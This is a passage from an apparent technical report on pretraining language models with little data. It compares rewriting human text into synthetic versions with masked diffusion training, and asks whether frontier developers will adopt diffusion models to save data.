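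Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured the gain from rewriting against a baseline with tuned weight decay. They took 200 million tokens of web text and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times. Then they trained autoregressive models with 300 million parameters, tuning the weight decay, learning rate, number of epochs and share of synthetic text for each number of rewrites. With 32 rewrites, the loss on human text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a data multiplier of 1.48, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. Joining a document and all its rewrites into one long document raised the multiplier to 1.64. Splitting the original and inserting model-written explanations that link its parts raised it to 1.80. A multiplier of 1.48 would delay the shortage by about five months, and one of 1.80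 by about eight.

The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totaled about 3.7 billion tokens, but they improved the model only as much as another 96 million tokens of human text would have. It therefore took almost 40 rewritten tokens to match one additional token of human text.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, got larger gains by training the model that does the rewriting. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and covering material the model being trained had not yet learned. They tested models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, and report that rewriting gave 3.4 to 5.2 times as much effective data as rereading the original text.

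One of their other comparisons comes close to measuring a data multiplier, which a ratio of effective data does not. A 400-million-parameter model trained on 0.4 billion human tokens and their rewrites averaged 47.8% on nine tests. The same model averaged 47.3% when trained repeatedly on 1.2 billion human tokens until it stopped improving. By this measure, rewriting more than tripled the value of the text, but some of the gain may be specific to the tests, because the rewriter turned many documents into questions and answers that resemble test items. At 1.1 billion parameters, the model with rewrites scored higher on CommonsenseQA than one trained on the same number of fresh human tokens (45.9% against 40.6%), but lower on HellaSwag (49.2% against 52.6%). The comparison also doesn't measure the gain that stronger weight decay would have given the model trained on repeated human text.

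In both studies, the rewriter had learned from far more text than the model it was helping, so some of the gain may be knowledge from outside the corpus. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed most of this advantage. They started with 5 billion tokens of educational web text and trained each rewriter on that text alone, with the same number of parameters as the model it would write for. To teach it to follow instructions, they added only 1,000 example documents that a stronger model had rewritten. They also counted the compute spent on rewriting:

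C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_w × s × D

N_w is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and s is the share of rewritten tokens in the training set. The factor of 4 covers reading the source and writing the new version, each of which takes two FLOP per parameter per token. When the rewriter is the same size as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes 10N FLOP in total, two thirds more than a reread one.

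Even counting the compute used for rewriting, the best mixture reached a lower loss than the best run on human text alone at every model size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites was 13% with compute equal to three passes over the human text, and 71% with compute equal to 24 passes. By the formula above, the model with the 71% share trained on 81 billion tokens, which included about 12 rewritten versions of the corpus and fewer than five passes over the original. Most of its compute went into generating the rewrites and training on them instead of repeating the human text.

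The baseline could again have been better. The models trained only on human text began to overfit after about three epochs, whereas in earlier studies strongly regularized models did best with 8 to 32 epochs. Rewriting helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM, another collection of web text, which suggests that good source text gains less from rewriting.

### Does rewriting still help large models?

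Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, predict that it does not. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, tuned the learning rate and weight decay, and estimated the most that unlimited rereading or rewriting can add to a dataset. They express this ceiling as a multiple of the unique text U:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

For rereading, both exponents are about −0.4. For rewriting, ρ is −1.52 and σ is −1.30, so the benefit shrinks much faster as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted values imply that rereading can make a dataset worth up to about 5 times its size for a model with 600 million parameters and about 2.5 times for one with 7 billion. For rewriting, the limits are 1.7 times and about 1.03 times.

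The prediction for 7 billion parameters is extrapolated from models less than a tenth of that size. The design also put rewriting at a disadvantage, because the models trained on rewrites read each human-written document only once. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, the best mixtures combined rewriting with a few passes over the originals.

Roberts and colleagues dispute the prediction, citing a 22-billion-parameter model that they trained with 10²² FLOP. With 32% rewritten text in its training data, its average loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained on human text alone. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because human text was plentiful in that experiment and the model that did the rewriting had learned from collections of code that the human text lacked. About a third of the average improvement came from one test set of code. On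 two samples of ordinary web pages, the model trained with rewrites did slightly worse.

Newly generated text gives a better reason to expect gains in larger models. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a method in which a model learns from the human corpus itself to write new documents related to existing ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in experiments with about a trillion training tokens, the best amount of such text rose from about 125 billion tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 250 billion for a 6-billion-parameter model. That was the largest amount tested, so the best amount for the larger model could be higher.

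These shares set a rough limit on how much synthetic text can extend the human supply. If a share s of the training set is synthetic and as useful as the text it replaces, the training set can be 1/(1 − s) times as large as the human text alone. A share of 30% makes it 1.4 times as large, which delays the shortage by about five months. A share of 71% would make it 3.4 times as large and delay the shortage by 1.4 years, but Roberts and colleagues found that share best only with a small corpus and plentiful compute.

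### Model collapse

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups warned that training on synthetic text would make models worse. According to Yu and Xiong's summary, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that rare content gradually disappears when each model learns from the output of the one before. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

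Developers who rewrite human text avoid this chain by keeping the original text and starting each rewrite from it. The fact stays in the training set even if the rewrites are poor. Later experiments with mixtures of human and synthetic text support this approach. In the trillion-token experiments, some synthetic text was better than none, and in Roberts and colleagues' largest runs, a 32% share of synthetic text gave a lower loss on general text than 0%, 50% or 100%.

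Yu and Xiong's method produces new rewrites in several rounds. When they trained only on the latest round instead of adding it to the earlier ones, the gain in effective data fell from 5.2-fold to 2.8-fold. To test whether rewriting changed the subject matter, they sorted 500 documents into eight groups of similar meaning. After rewriting, 99% stayed in the same group, compared with 42% when an ordinary model that they had not trained to be faithful did the rewriting. The rewrites were still somewhat more predictable than human text, so some loss of variety remained.

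Model collapse is therefore a risk of using synthetic text carelessly, not a general reason to avoid it. Developers who collect new web pages have less control, because some pages already contain model output. To limit this, Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023.

### Why the gains may overlap

Rewriting and random masking both turn one document into many different exercises. In "The ferry left before the storm", a masked diffusion model sometimes has to predict "ferry" from "storm", but an autoregressive model never does, because "storm" comes after "ferry". If a rewriter turns the sentence into "Before the storm came, the ferry left", the autoregressive model also has to predict "ferry" from "storm". With enough rewrites, it would practice many of the predictions that diffusion gets from hiding words.

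Several findings fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues traced diffusion's advantage to the hidden tokens and found that ordinary regularization could replace it. Rewriting also seems to regularize. When Kim and colleagues joined the rewrites of each document, the best number of passes over the human text rose from 16 to 32. If both methods help mainly by delaying memorization, a developer who has used one has less memorization left to prevent with the other.

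Rewriting also postpones the point at which diffusion pulls ahead, since Ni and colleagues found that more unique text and better text both delay it. The 32 rewrites of 200 million tokens increased distinct tokens about 20-fold. If all of these counted as unique text, the crossover would require about 650 times as much compute under the crossover law. If the rewrites were only as useful as having 1.48 times as much text, it would require 2.3 times as much. The actual increase is probably between these figures.

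With the best mixtures, models also repeat the human text too few times for diffusion to help much. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, the model with the most compute made fewer than five passes over the human text. With so few passes, repeated text is still almost as good as new text for training an autoregressive model.

### Why they may add up

A rewriter can replace "left" with "sailed" and "storm" with "gale", and add that ferries often stay in port in high winds. Masking only hides words, so a diffusion model trained a hundred times on the original text learns none of this unless it appears elsewhere in the corpus. Added knowledge can have a large effect. With 10²² FLOP, Roberts and colleagues' models reached a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on programming tests when trained only on rewrites, compared with 1.04 when trained only on human text. The rewrites gave better results because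 the rewriter had learned from better code.

The benefit of training on varied versions of a text depends on the kind of variation. Chen and colleagues rearranged passages so that an autoregressive model had to fill in a missing middle part. This produced many new exercises but did not delay overfitting, whereas reversing sequences or replacing words at random did. Rewriting a text and masking it might provide different kinds of variation.

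An experiment with ensembles shows that the gains from different methods for saving text can overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Self-distillation, which trains a model partly on text from an earlier model of the same kind, improves a single model. But when Kim and colleagues combined it with ensembles, the estimated lowest loss was 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary models. Rewriting lowered that estimate by at least 0.12 nats. Since all these models had tuned weight decay, rewriting must do more than prevent overfitting.

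This is the best evidence that rewriting would help a diffusion model too. It is less clear that diffusion would help a developer who already uses both rewriting and strong weight decay.

A diffusion model might also make better use of expensive synthetic text, such as long explanations from a very large model. If a developer can afford only a small amount of this text, a model that can learn from a hundred passes over it gets more from each token. This advantage would disappear if a smaller model could produce text of the same quality, because the developer could then generate more text instead of repeating it.

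### An experiment that would decide the question

The studies of diffusion on repeated text used human text, and the studies of rewriting used autoregressive models. None of them trained both kinds of model on the same mix of human and synthetic text. An experiment with four conditions would do so. The table shows its possible results as data multipliers. The value for diffusion is 1.4, which is what remains of its threefold gain after allowing for weight decay. The value for rewriting is rounded from 1.48.

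| | Human text only | Human text and rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 1 | 1.5 |
| Diffusion model | 1.4 | 2.1 if the gains are independent, 1.5 if they overlap completely |

If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a multiplier of 2.1 delays the shortage by ten months, and a multiplier of 1.5 delays it by five and a half. If these values are realistic, whether the gains overlap changes the projected date by only about four and a half months.

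Researchers would have to tune the weight decay, learning rate, number of epochs and model size separately in each condition, because earlier comparisons that used shared settings were misleading. They should measure loss on human text that neither model was trained on. The diffusion loss is an upper bound, so it is hard to compare the two rows of the table. But if the bound is about equally loose in both diffusion conditions, it hardly affects the comparison of how much rewriting helps each kind of model.

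Kim and colleagues have already run the two autoregressive conditions, half of the experiment, on a model with 300 million parameters. They got losses of 3.55 and 3.41 and published their code. The diffusion runs would each take up to 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 100 billion training tokens, or 500 times the amount of human text. Testing 27 combinations of settings in both diffusion conditions would take about 10²² FLOP, less than Ni and colleagues spent on one of their code models. Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a rewriter trained only on the same human text, as Roberts and colleagues did, to separate the effect of varied wording from that of added knowledge. They could also vary the number of passes over the synthetic text to test whether diffusion models learn more from a small amount of it.

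### What each method costs

If the gains overlap, developers would presumably choose the method that needs less compute. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, reading the sources and writing 32 versions of each took about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This was 28 times the compute needed to train the baseline, because the rewriter was much larger than the model it wrote for. One diffusion run of 500 epochs on the same human text takes about the same amount of compute, so neither method has a clear advantage for the first model.

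Rewritten text can be generated once and reused by anyone with a copy, while diffusion requires extra epochs in every training run. The difference in compute therefore grows as a developer trains more models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. Roberts and colleagues then trained their own models on text from FinePhrase without having to generate it again. By their formula, a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters could produce the whole set with about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

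At web scale, rewriting text with a small model would take very little compute compared with training. Roberts and colleagues cite evidence that rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters bring little further benefit. A model of that size could rewrite 100 trillion tokens with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single training pass over those tokens by the 20-trillion-parameter model at the data wall would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. Training on the rewritten text would take as much compute as another pass over the original, so nearly all of the compute would still go to training. Switching to diffusion, in contrast, would multiply the training compute by at least 3 in the most favorable estimates for fresh text.

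These figures leave out some of the compute and work that rewriting requires. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it, and someone has to check the rewrites for invented facts. Some of the best rewrites may also be hard to reuse. Part of the gain from Yu and Xiong's method comes from adapting the rewriter to what a particular model has yet to learn. Without that adaptation, the gain in effective data fell from 5.2-fold to 2.7-fold. A developer who adapted the text to every new model would have to generate it again each time, though with a small rewriter this would still take far less compute than a hundred epochs of training.

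## Are frontier developers likely to adopt diffusion to save data?

Companies and university groups have released several diffusion language models since 2025, and most promote them as a faster way to generate text. They rarely mention saving training text. Many of the models were also converted from fully trained autoregressive models, so their makers had already used all the text that autoregressive training requires. To save text, a developer would have to do most of a model's pretraining with diffusion and make many passes over the same data.

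### What developers have released

Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Diffusion in 2025 but offered it only through a proprietary interface. In June 2026 it released DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that anyone can download. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) presents very fast generation as the model's main advantage, as does Google's guide for developers.

*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen et al., 2026) describes a family of NVIDIA models that can generate text autoregressively, by diffusion, or by drafting tokens with diffusion and checking them autoregressively. Zyphra made *ZAYA1-8B-Diffusion-Preview* by converting an autoregressive model it had already built. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2* advertises a commercial diffusion model that generates 1,009 tokens per second.

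The LLaDA models come from more academic work. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the original LLaDA from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models* to show that the main abilities of language models do not depend on autoregression. The larger models in *LLaDA2.0* (2025) were converted from autoregressive models. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) again trained from scratch in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, producing iLLaDA at Renmin University and ByteDance.

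| Model | Parameters | Training text | Origin | Advantage its makers claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 25.2 billion, 3.8 billion active | Gemma 4's text, plus less than 10% as many tokens again | Converted from Gemma 4 | About 1,500 tokens per second on one chip |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | 3, 8 and 14 billion | In tests of the method, 1 trillion tokens of autoregression, then 25 billion with both objectives | Autoregression first, then both objectives | Four times the output speed of Qwen3-8B |
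| ZAYA1-8B-Diffusion-Preview | 8 billion | The base model's text, plus 1.1 trillion tokens | Converted from ZAYA1-8B | 4.6 to 7.7 times faster generation |
| Mercury 2 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Speed and low price |
| LLaDA2.0 | Up to 100 billion | The base models' text, plus the conversion data | Converted from autoregressive models | Quality close to autoregression, and better at some code and mathematics |
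| iLLaDA | 7.6 billion | 12 trillion tokens | Trained from scratch | Quality close to Qwen2.5 7B |

The NVIDIA models are harder to classify than the others. Fu and colleagues tested their method on Ministral 3 8B, an existing autoregressive model. They found that a long autoregressive stage before joint training raised the average score in diffusion mode by almost six points, and that keeping the autoregressive loss alongside the diffusion loss during joint training added another seven. They conclude that the two objectives work best together and recommend autoregressive generation when many people use a model at once.

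### Why speed is the main attraction

An autoregressive model produces one token each time it runs. For every token, the chip has to load the model's active parameters from memory, and when it is serving a single user, this takes longer than the arithmetic. A diffusion model can produce many tokens for each load. DiffusionGemma fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole block about 12 times. Each revision takes 13.56 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 chip and yields 19.74 finished tokens on average, so its speed is

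19.74 tokens ÷ 0.01356 seconds ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with an add-on that drafts a few tokens ahead for the model to check.

The gain in speed requires more arithmetic. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions to produce about 20 tokens, so it does roughly 13 times as much computation per token as Gemma 4. A chip has computing power to spare when it serves one user, but not when it is busy. In the DiffusionGemma Team's tests, Gemma 4 produced more text in total than DiffusionGemma once about 32 users shared a chip. The team had not yet optimized DiffusionGemma for many users, so this limit may rise. For now, a company with millions of users could use diffusion to sell faster replies, but probably not to lower its costs generally.

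Speed also influences the choice of block size, which may affect how well a model learns from repeated text. Wang and colleagues point out that an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. It is therefore nearly fully occupied when the number of users times the block size reaches about 256, for example with 8 users and blocks of 32 tokens. Beyond that, larger blocks add little speed. DiffusionGemma's blocks of 256 tokens suit a single user, while Zyphra chose 16 and NVIDIA 32. Small blocks probably preserve less of diffusion's advantage on repeated text, so a developer who optimizes for speed may give up part of the data saving.

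### Why conversion does not save text

The DiffusionGemma Team started from the finished version of Gemma 4 because pretraining a diffusion model from scratch would have taken too much compute. They then trained it as a diffusion model on less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4 had already processed. Conversion can't reduce the amount of text the original model needed, but it doesn't have to use up new text, because the extra tokens may repeat text that Gemma 4 had seen.

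Published figures for Dream 7B, an earlier conversion, show the same thing. Nie and colleagues list its training text as 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model it was converted from, plus 0.6 trillion for the diffusion stage. Dream averaged 61.4 on their eight tests and Qwen2.5 averaged 63.3, so the conversion used slightly more text and gave a slightly worse result.

Conversion could save text if a developer trained a model autoregressively for the first few passes over a corpus, then with diffusion for dozens more. In *Dual-objective Language Models*, the best mixtures for heavily repeated text also used diffusion for most of the training. DiffusionGemma, by contrast, processed more than 90% of its training tokens autoregressively. Its short diffusion stage changed how the model generates text, and was not an attempt to learn more from a corpus that autoregression had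 exhausted.

Conversion also reduced the model's quality. The table gives percentage scores for the original Gemma 4 and for DiffusionGemma in both of the ways it can generate text.

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive mode | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
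| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

The middle column helps separate two causes of the lower scores. On AIME, DiffusionGemma lost about 4 points from the additional training and another 15 from generating its answers by diffusion. On MMLU-Pro, nearly 4 of the 5 points it lost came from the training. Fast generation seems to hurt long calculations most, while the loss of knowledge happened mainly during conversion. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, Google recommends DiffusionGemma for quick responses but not for work where quality is critical.

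Other developers report smaller drops in performance. Zyphra found almost no decline after converting its model, and even some improvements, which it attributes partly to better training data. Fu and colleagues trained with and without the diffusion loss on the same number of tokens, and the average score in autoregressive mode was 72.6 with it and 72.5 without. Adding diffusion neither harmed the model nor helped it learn noticeably more from the text. This fits the repetition experiments, in which diffusion's advantage appeared only after many passes.

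The DiffusionGemma Team attribute their model's lower quality partly to the lack of diffusion pretraining, along with the short conversion stage, the decision to train for as few revisions as possible, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4. If the lack of diffusion pretraining is the main reason, a developer who wanted both speed and quality would have a reason to pretrain with diffusion, and might use text more efficiently as a side effect. But conversion takes far less compute. Even if each token in the diffusion stage takes twice as much compute as an ordinary one, the whole process needs at most about 1.2 times the compute of the original model. By the most favorable estimate, pretraining with diffusion needs at least 3 times as much to reach the same loss on fresh text.

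### iLLaDA and training from scratch

iLLaDA is the best public test of whether diffusion can replace autoregression from the start of training. Nie and colleagues trained it to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a sequence, not just within small blocks. It read about 1,600 tokens for each of its 7.6 billion parameters, and by the 6ND rule its pretraining took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Chinchilla's. The researchers compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, both as base models, which have only been pretrained, and as instruct models, which have also learned to follow instructions.

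| | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 12 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Base model, average of eight tests | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| Instruct model, average of seven tests | 67.1 | 77.1 |
| MATH | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| MBPP | 58.0 | 79.2 |

As a base model, iLLaDA matched Qwen2.5 with a third less training text. Taken at face value, this is a data multiplier of 1.5. But the two models were trained on different text, and iLLaDA appeared well over a year after Qwen2.5, so its developers may have had better data. Nie and colleagues say they lacked the compute for a fully matched comparison with an autoregressive model.

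They also scored multiple-choice tests by a method that suits diffusion. They revealed the tokens of each candidate answer one at a time, starting with the one the model was most confident about, instead of using the usual upper bound on the loss. This raised iLLaDA's score by 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 2.3 on HellaSwag. These gains account for more than half of its 0.6-point lead in the average of eight tests. The method may still be fairer than the bound, but such a small lead is best treated as a tie.

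The gap after instruction tuning is much larger. Further training raised Qwen2.5's score on MBPP by 15.6 points and iLLaDA's by only 0.2. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. This explanation is plausible but untested. The Decoder also notes that iLLaDA can get stuck in loops when reasoning about harder tasks.

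The experiment doesn't show whether diffusion would help when text runs short. Nie and colleagues describe a pretraining corpus of 12 trillion tokens, but the main text of their paper doesn't give the number of epochs or unique tokens. Their wording suggests that the model was trained on most of the text only once. They didn't need to repeat any of it, because the usable part of the indexed web is about eight times as large.

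They did repeat the text used for instruction tuning, training the model on about 25 billion tokens for 12 epochs, or 300 billion tokens in all. Scores on tests of mathematics and academic knowledge generally rose with the number of epochs, and the researchers stopped at 12 only because they ran short of compute. They see this as the same effect Ni and colleagues found in pretraining. But they did not train an autoregressive model on the same text for comparison, and well-regularized autoregressive models can also benefit from 8 to 32 epochs. The result shows that a developer can reuse instruction data with diffusion, but not that diffusion benefits more from the reuse than autoregression would.

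### The case against switching

A developer short of text could instead spend the compute that diffusion requires on a larger autoregressive model, more reinforcement learning, or training on rewritten text. Stronger weight decay and masked inputs also get more out of the same text, and the resulting model still runs on existing systems. To be worth adopting, diffusion would have to beat the best combination of these methods.

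Existing software and experience also favor autoregression. Zyphra writes that few methods for training a diffusion model from scratch are known, and that conversion let it reuse its pretraining systems. It adds that software for running diffusion models is much less optimized than software for autoregressive ones. Software support is improving. DiffusionGemma has the same architecture as Gemma 4, so Google says developers need to add only the step that revises a block. Google also worked with the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to support DiffusionGemma. But these improvements help converted models as much as those pretrained with diffusion.

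Reinforcement learning is less mature for diffusion models. Common methods raise the probability of high-reward answers, but a diffusion model usually provides only a bound on that probability. Researchers have developed several workarounds, and the DiffusionGemma Team combined reinforcement learning with training to generate in fewer steps. This raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points and increased the tokens generated per step from about 5 to nearly 20. It also nearly halved the length of the answers. The team acknowledge that the model therefore misses some of the gains that longer reasoning can bring. This is a serious drawback for a developer competing on difficult tasks.

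Scale adds to the risk. iLLaDA's pretraining used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, and a run at the data wall would use about 90,000 times as much as iLLaDA's. By the 6ND rule, iLLaDA took five times as much compute as the original LLaDA, which appeared 16 months earlier. Compute therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year between the two models, slower than the fivefold annual growth at the frontier. A large company could skip the intermediate sizes, but it would be committing one of its most expensive training runs to a method that nobody has publicly tested at anything close to that scale.

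### The case for switching

Compute is growing faster than the supply of text, so a developer may eventually have more compute than it can use productively on fresh text. Diffusion would then become more attractive, if Prabhudesai and colleagues are right that its slow start is due to a shortage of compute rather than text.

Saving data will be a stronger reason to adopt diffusion later than it is now. Zyphra says there is "no advantage" to training with diffusion, because training already keeps chips fully occupied, whereas generation leaves idle capacity that diffusion can use. Fu and colleagues write that diffusion models need substantially more data than autoregressive ones to perform equally well. Both statements apply to a developer with plenty of text, so they don't contradict the experiments in which models could get more training only by repeating the same text.

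Researchers who favor diffusion mostly give reasons other than saving data. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, writes that data efficiency may become more important "in the longer term". He attributes part of the present interest in diffusion to a change in how developers judge models. They used to focus on getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute, which put diffusion at a disadvantage, but now they also consider how models perform in use. He thinks diffusion and autoregression may coexist, sometimes in the same system.

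Kuleshov, a senior author of the study by Wang and colleagues, is more optimistic about pretraining. Wang and colleagues conclude that training diffusion models from scratch is "far more viable than previously assumed". They base this on a smaller compute handicap and fast generation, not on gains from repeating text. If the handicap continued to shrink, developers might adopt diffusion for its speed and later find that it also helped them reuse text.

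Faster generation could also lower the cost of training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write large numbers of practice answers, and Zyphra argues that diffusion makes them much cheaper to produce. This saving becomes more valuable as developers shift compute to this stage. But a model converted to diffusion would provide the same saving, so although this is a good reason to use diffusion for generation, it is a weak reason to use it for pretraining.

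Frontier developers therefore have more reason to choose conversion than diffusion pretraining while text is still available. They seem unlikely to switch to diffusion pretraining to save data before the projected shortage in 2028. They would be more likely to switch if autoregressive models stopped gaining from better regularization and rewritten text while compute kept growing, or if a large experiment showed that diffusion had an advantage over a well-tuned autoregressive model.

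### Fields with little text

Developers may find diffusion worthwhile sooner in fields where text is already scarce, such as rare languages, less common programming languages and clinical records, because smaller datasets require much less compute. For a collection of 1 billion tokens, the crossover law of Prabhudesai and colleagues gives about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, around 40% of its maximum, would need about 4,900 hours, so 64 of them could finish in a little over three days. A university or a hospital network could manage that.

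Specialists would rarely train a model on such a small collection alone. They would more likely start with a general model, which has already learned grammar and common facts, and continue training it on their own text. The DiffusionGemma Team provide tools for training their model further, and report that others have already adapted it to draft radiology reports and transcribe speech. They recommend it for such uses because it is fast and easy to adapt. To find out whether it also makes better use of scarce text than Gemma 4, researchers would have to train both models on the same small collection for many epochs, tuning regularization separately for each.

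A model trained on a patient's clinical record hundreds of times may memorize it and later reproduce private details. Hospitals would need to test for leaks before using such a model, even if it were a diffusion model.

Adoption in such fields would not by itself change the projected date of the data wall, which depends on the largest general training sets. But it could provide the first evidence of whether diffusion saves text outside controlled experiments.

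### What would count as adoption to save data

The release of another fast diffusion model would say little about whether developers are trying to save text. Neither would the use of diffusion to draft tokens for an autoregressive model, which Dieleman describes as increasingly common. Stronger signs would be:

- A developer pretrains a model mainly with diffusion and reports dozens of passes over the same text, giving the number of unique tokens separately from the total.
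- A developer trains a model with diffusion but has it generate text autoregressively. This gives up the gain in speed, so better learning would be the likely motive. DiffusionGemma shows that one set of parameters can work in both ways.
- A developer hides tokens across whole sequences or very large blocks during training, even though smaller blocks would need less compute and be fast enough for its users.
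- A developer publishes a comparison on a trillion or more unique tokens in which diffusion beats an autoregressive model with tuned weight decay, and then uses diffusion in its next large model.

Outsiders might miss several of these signs. The developers of the most capable closed models mostly do not disclose their training objectives or how often they repeat their data. Even for Mercury 2, which is openly a diffusion model, the DiffusionGemma Team had to list the size as unknown and estimate the speed by sending requests. A model trained by diffusion that wrote its answers one token at a time would look to its users like any other autoregressive model, so a company could adopt diffusion to save text without anyone else noticing.
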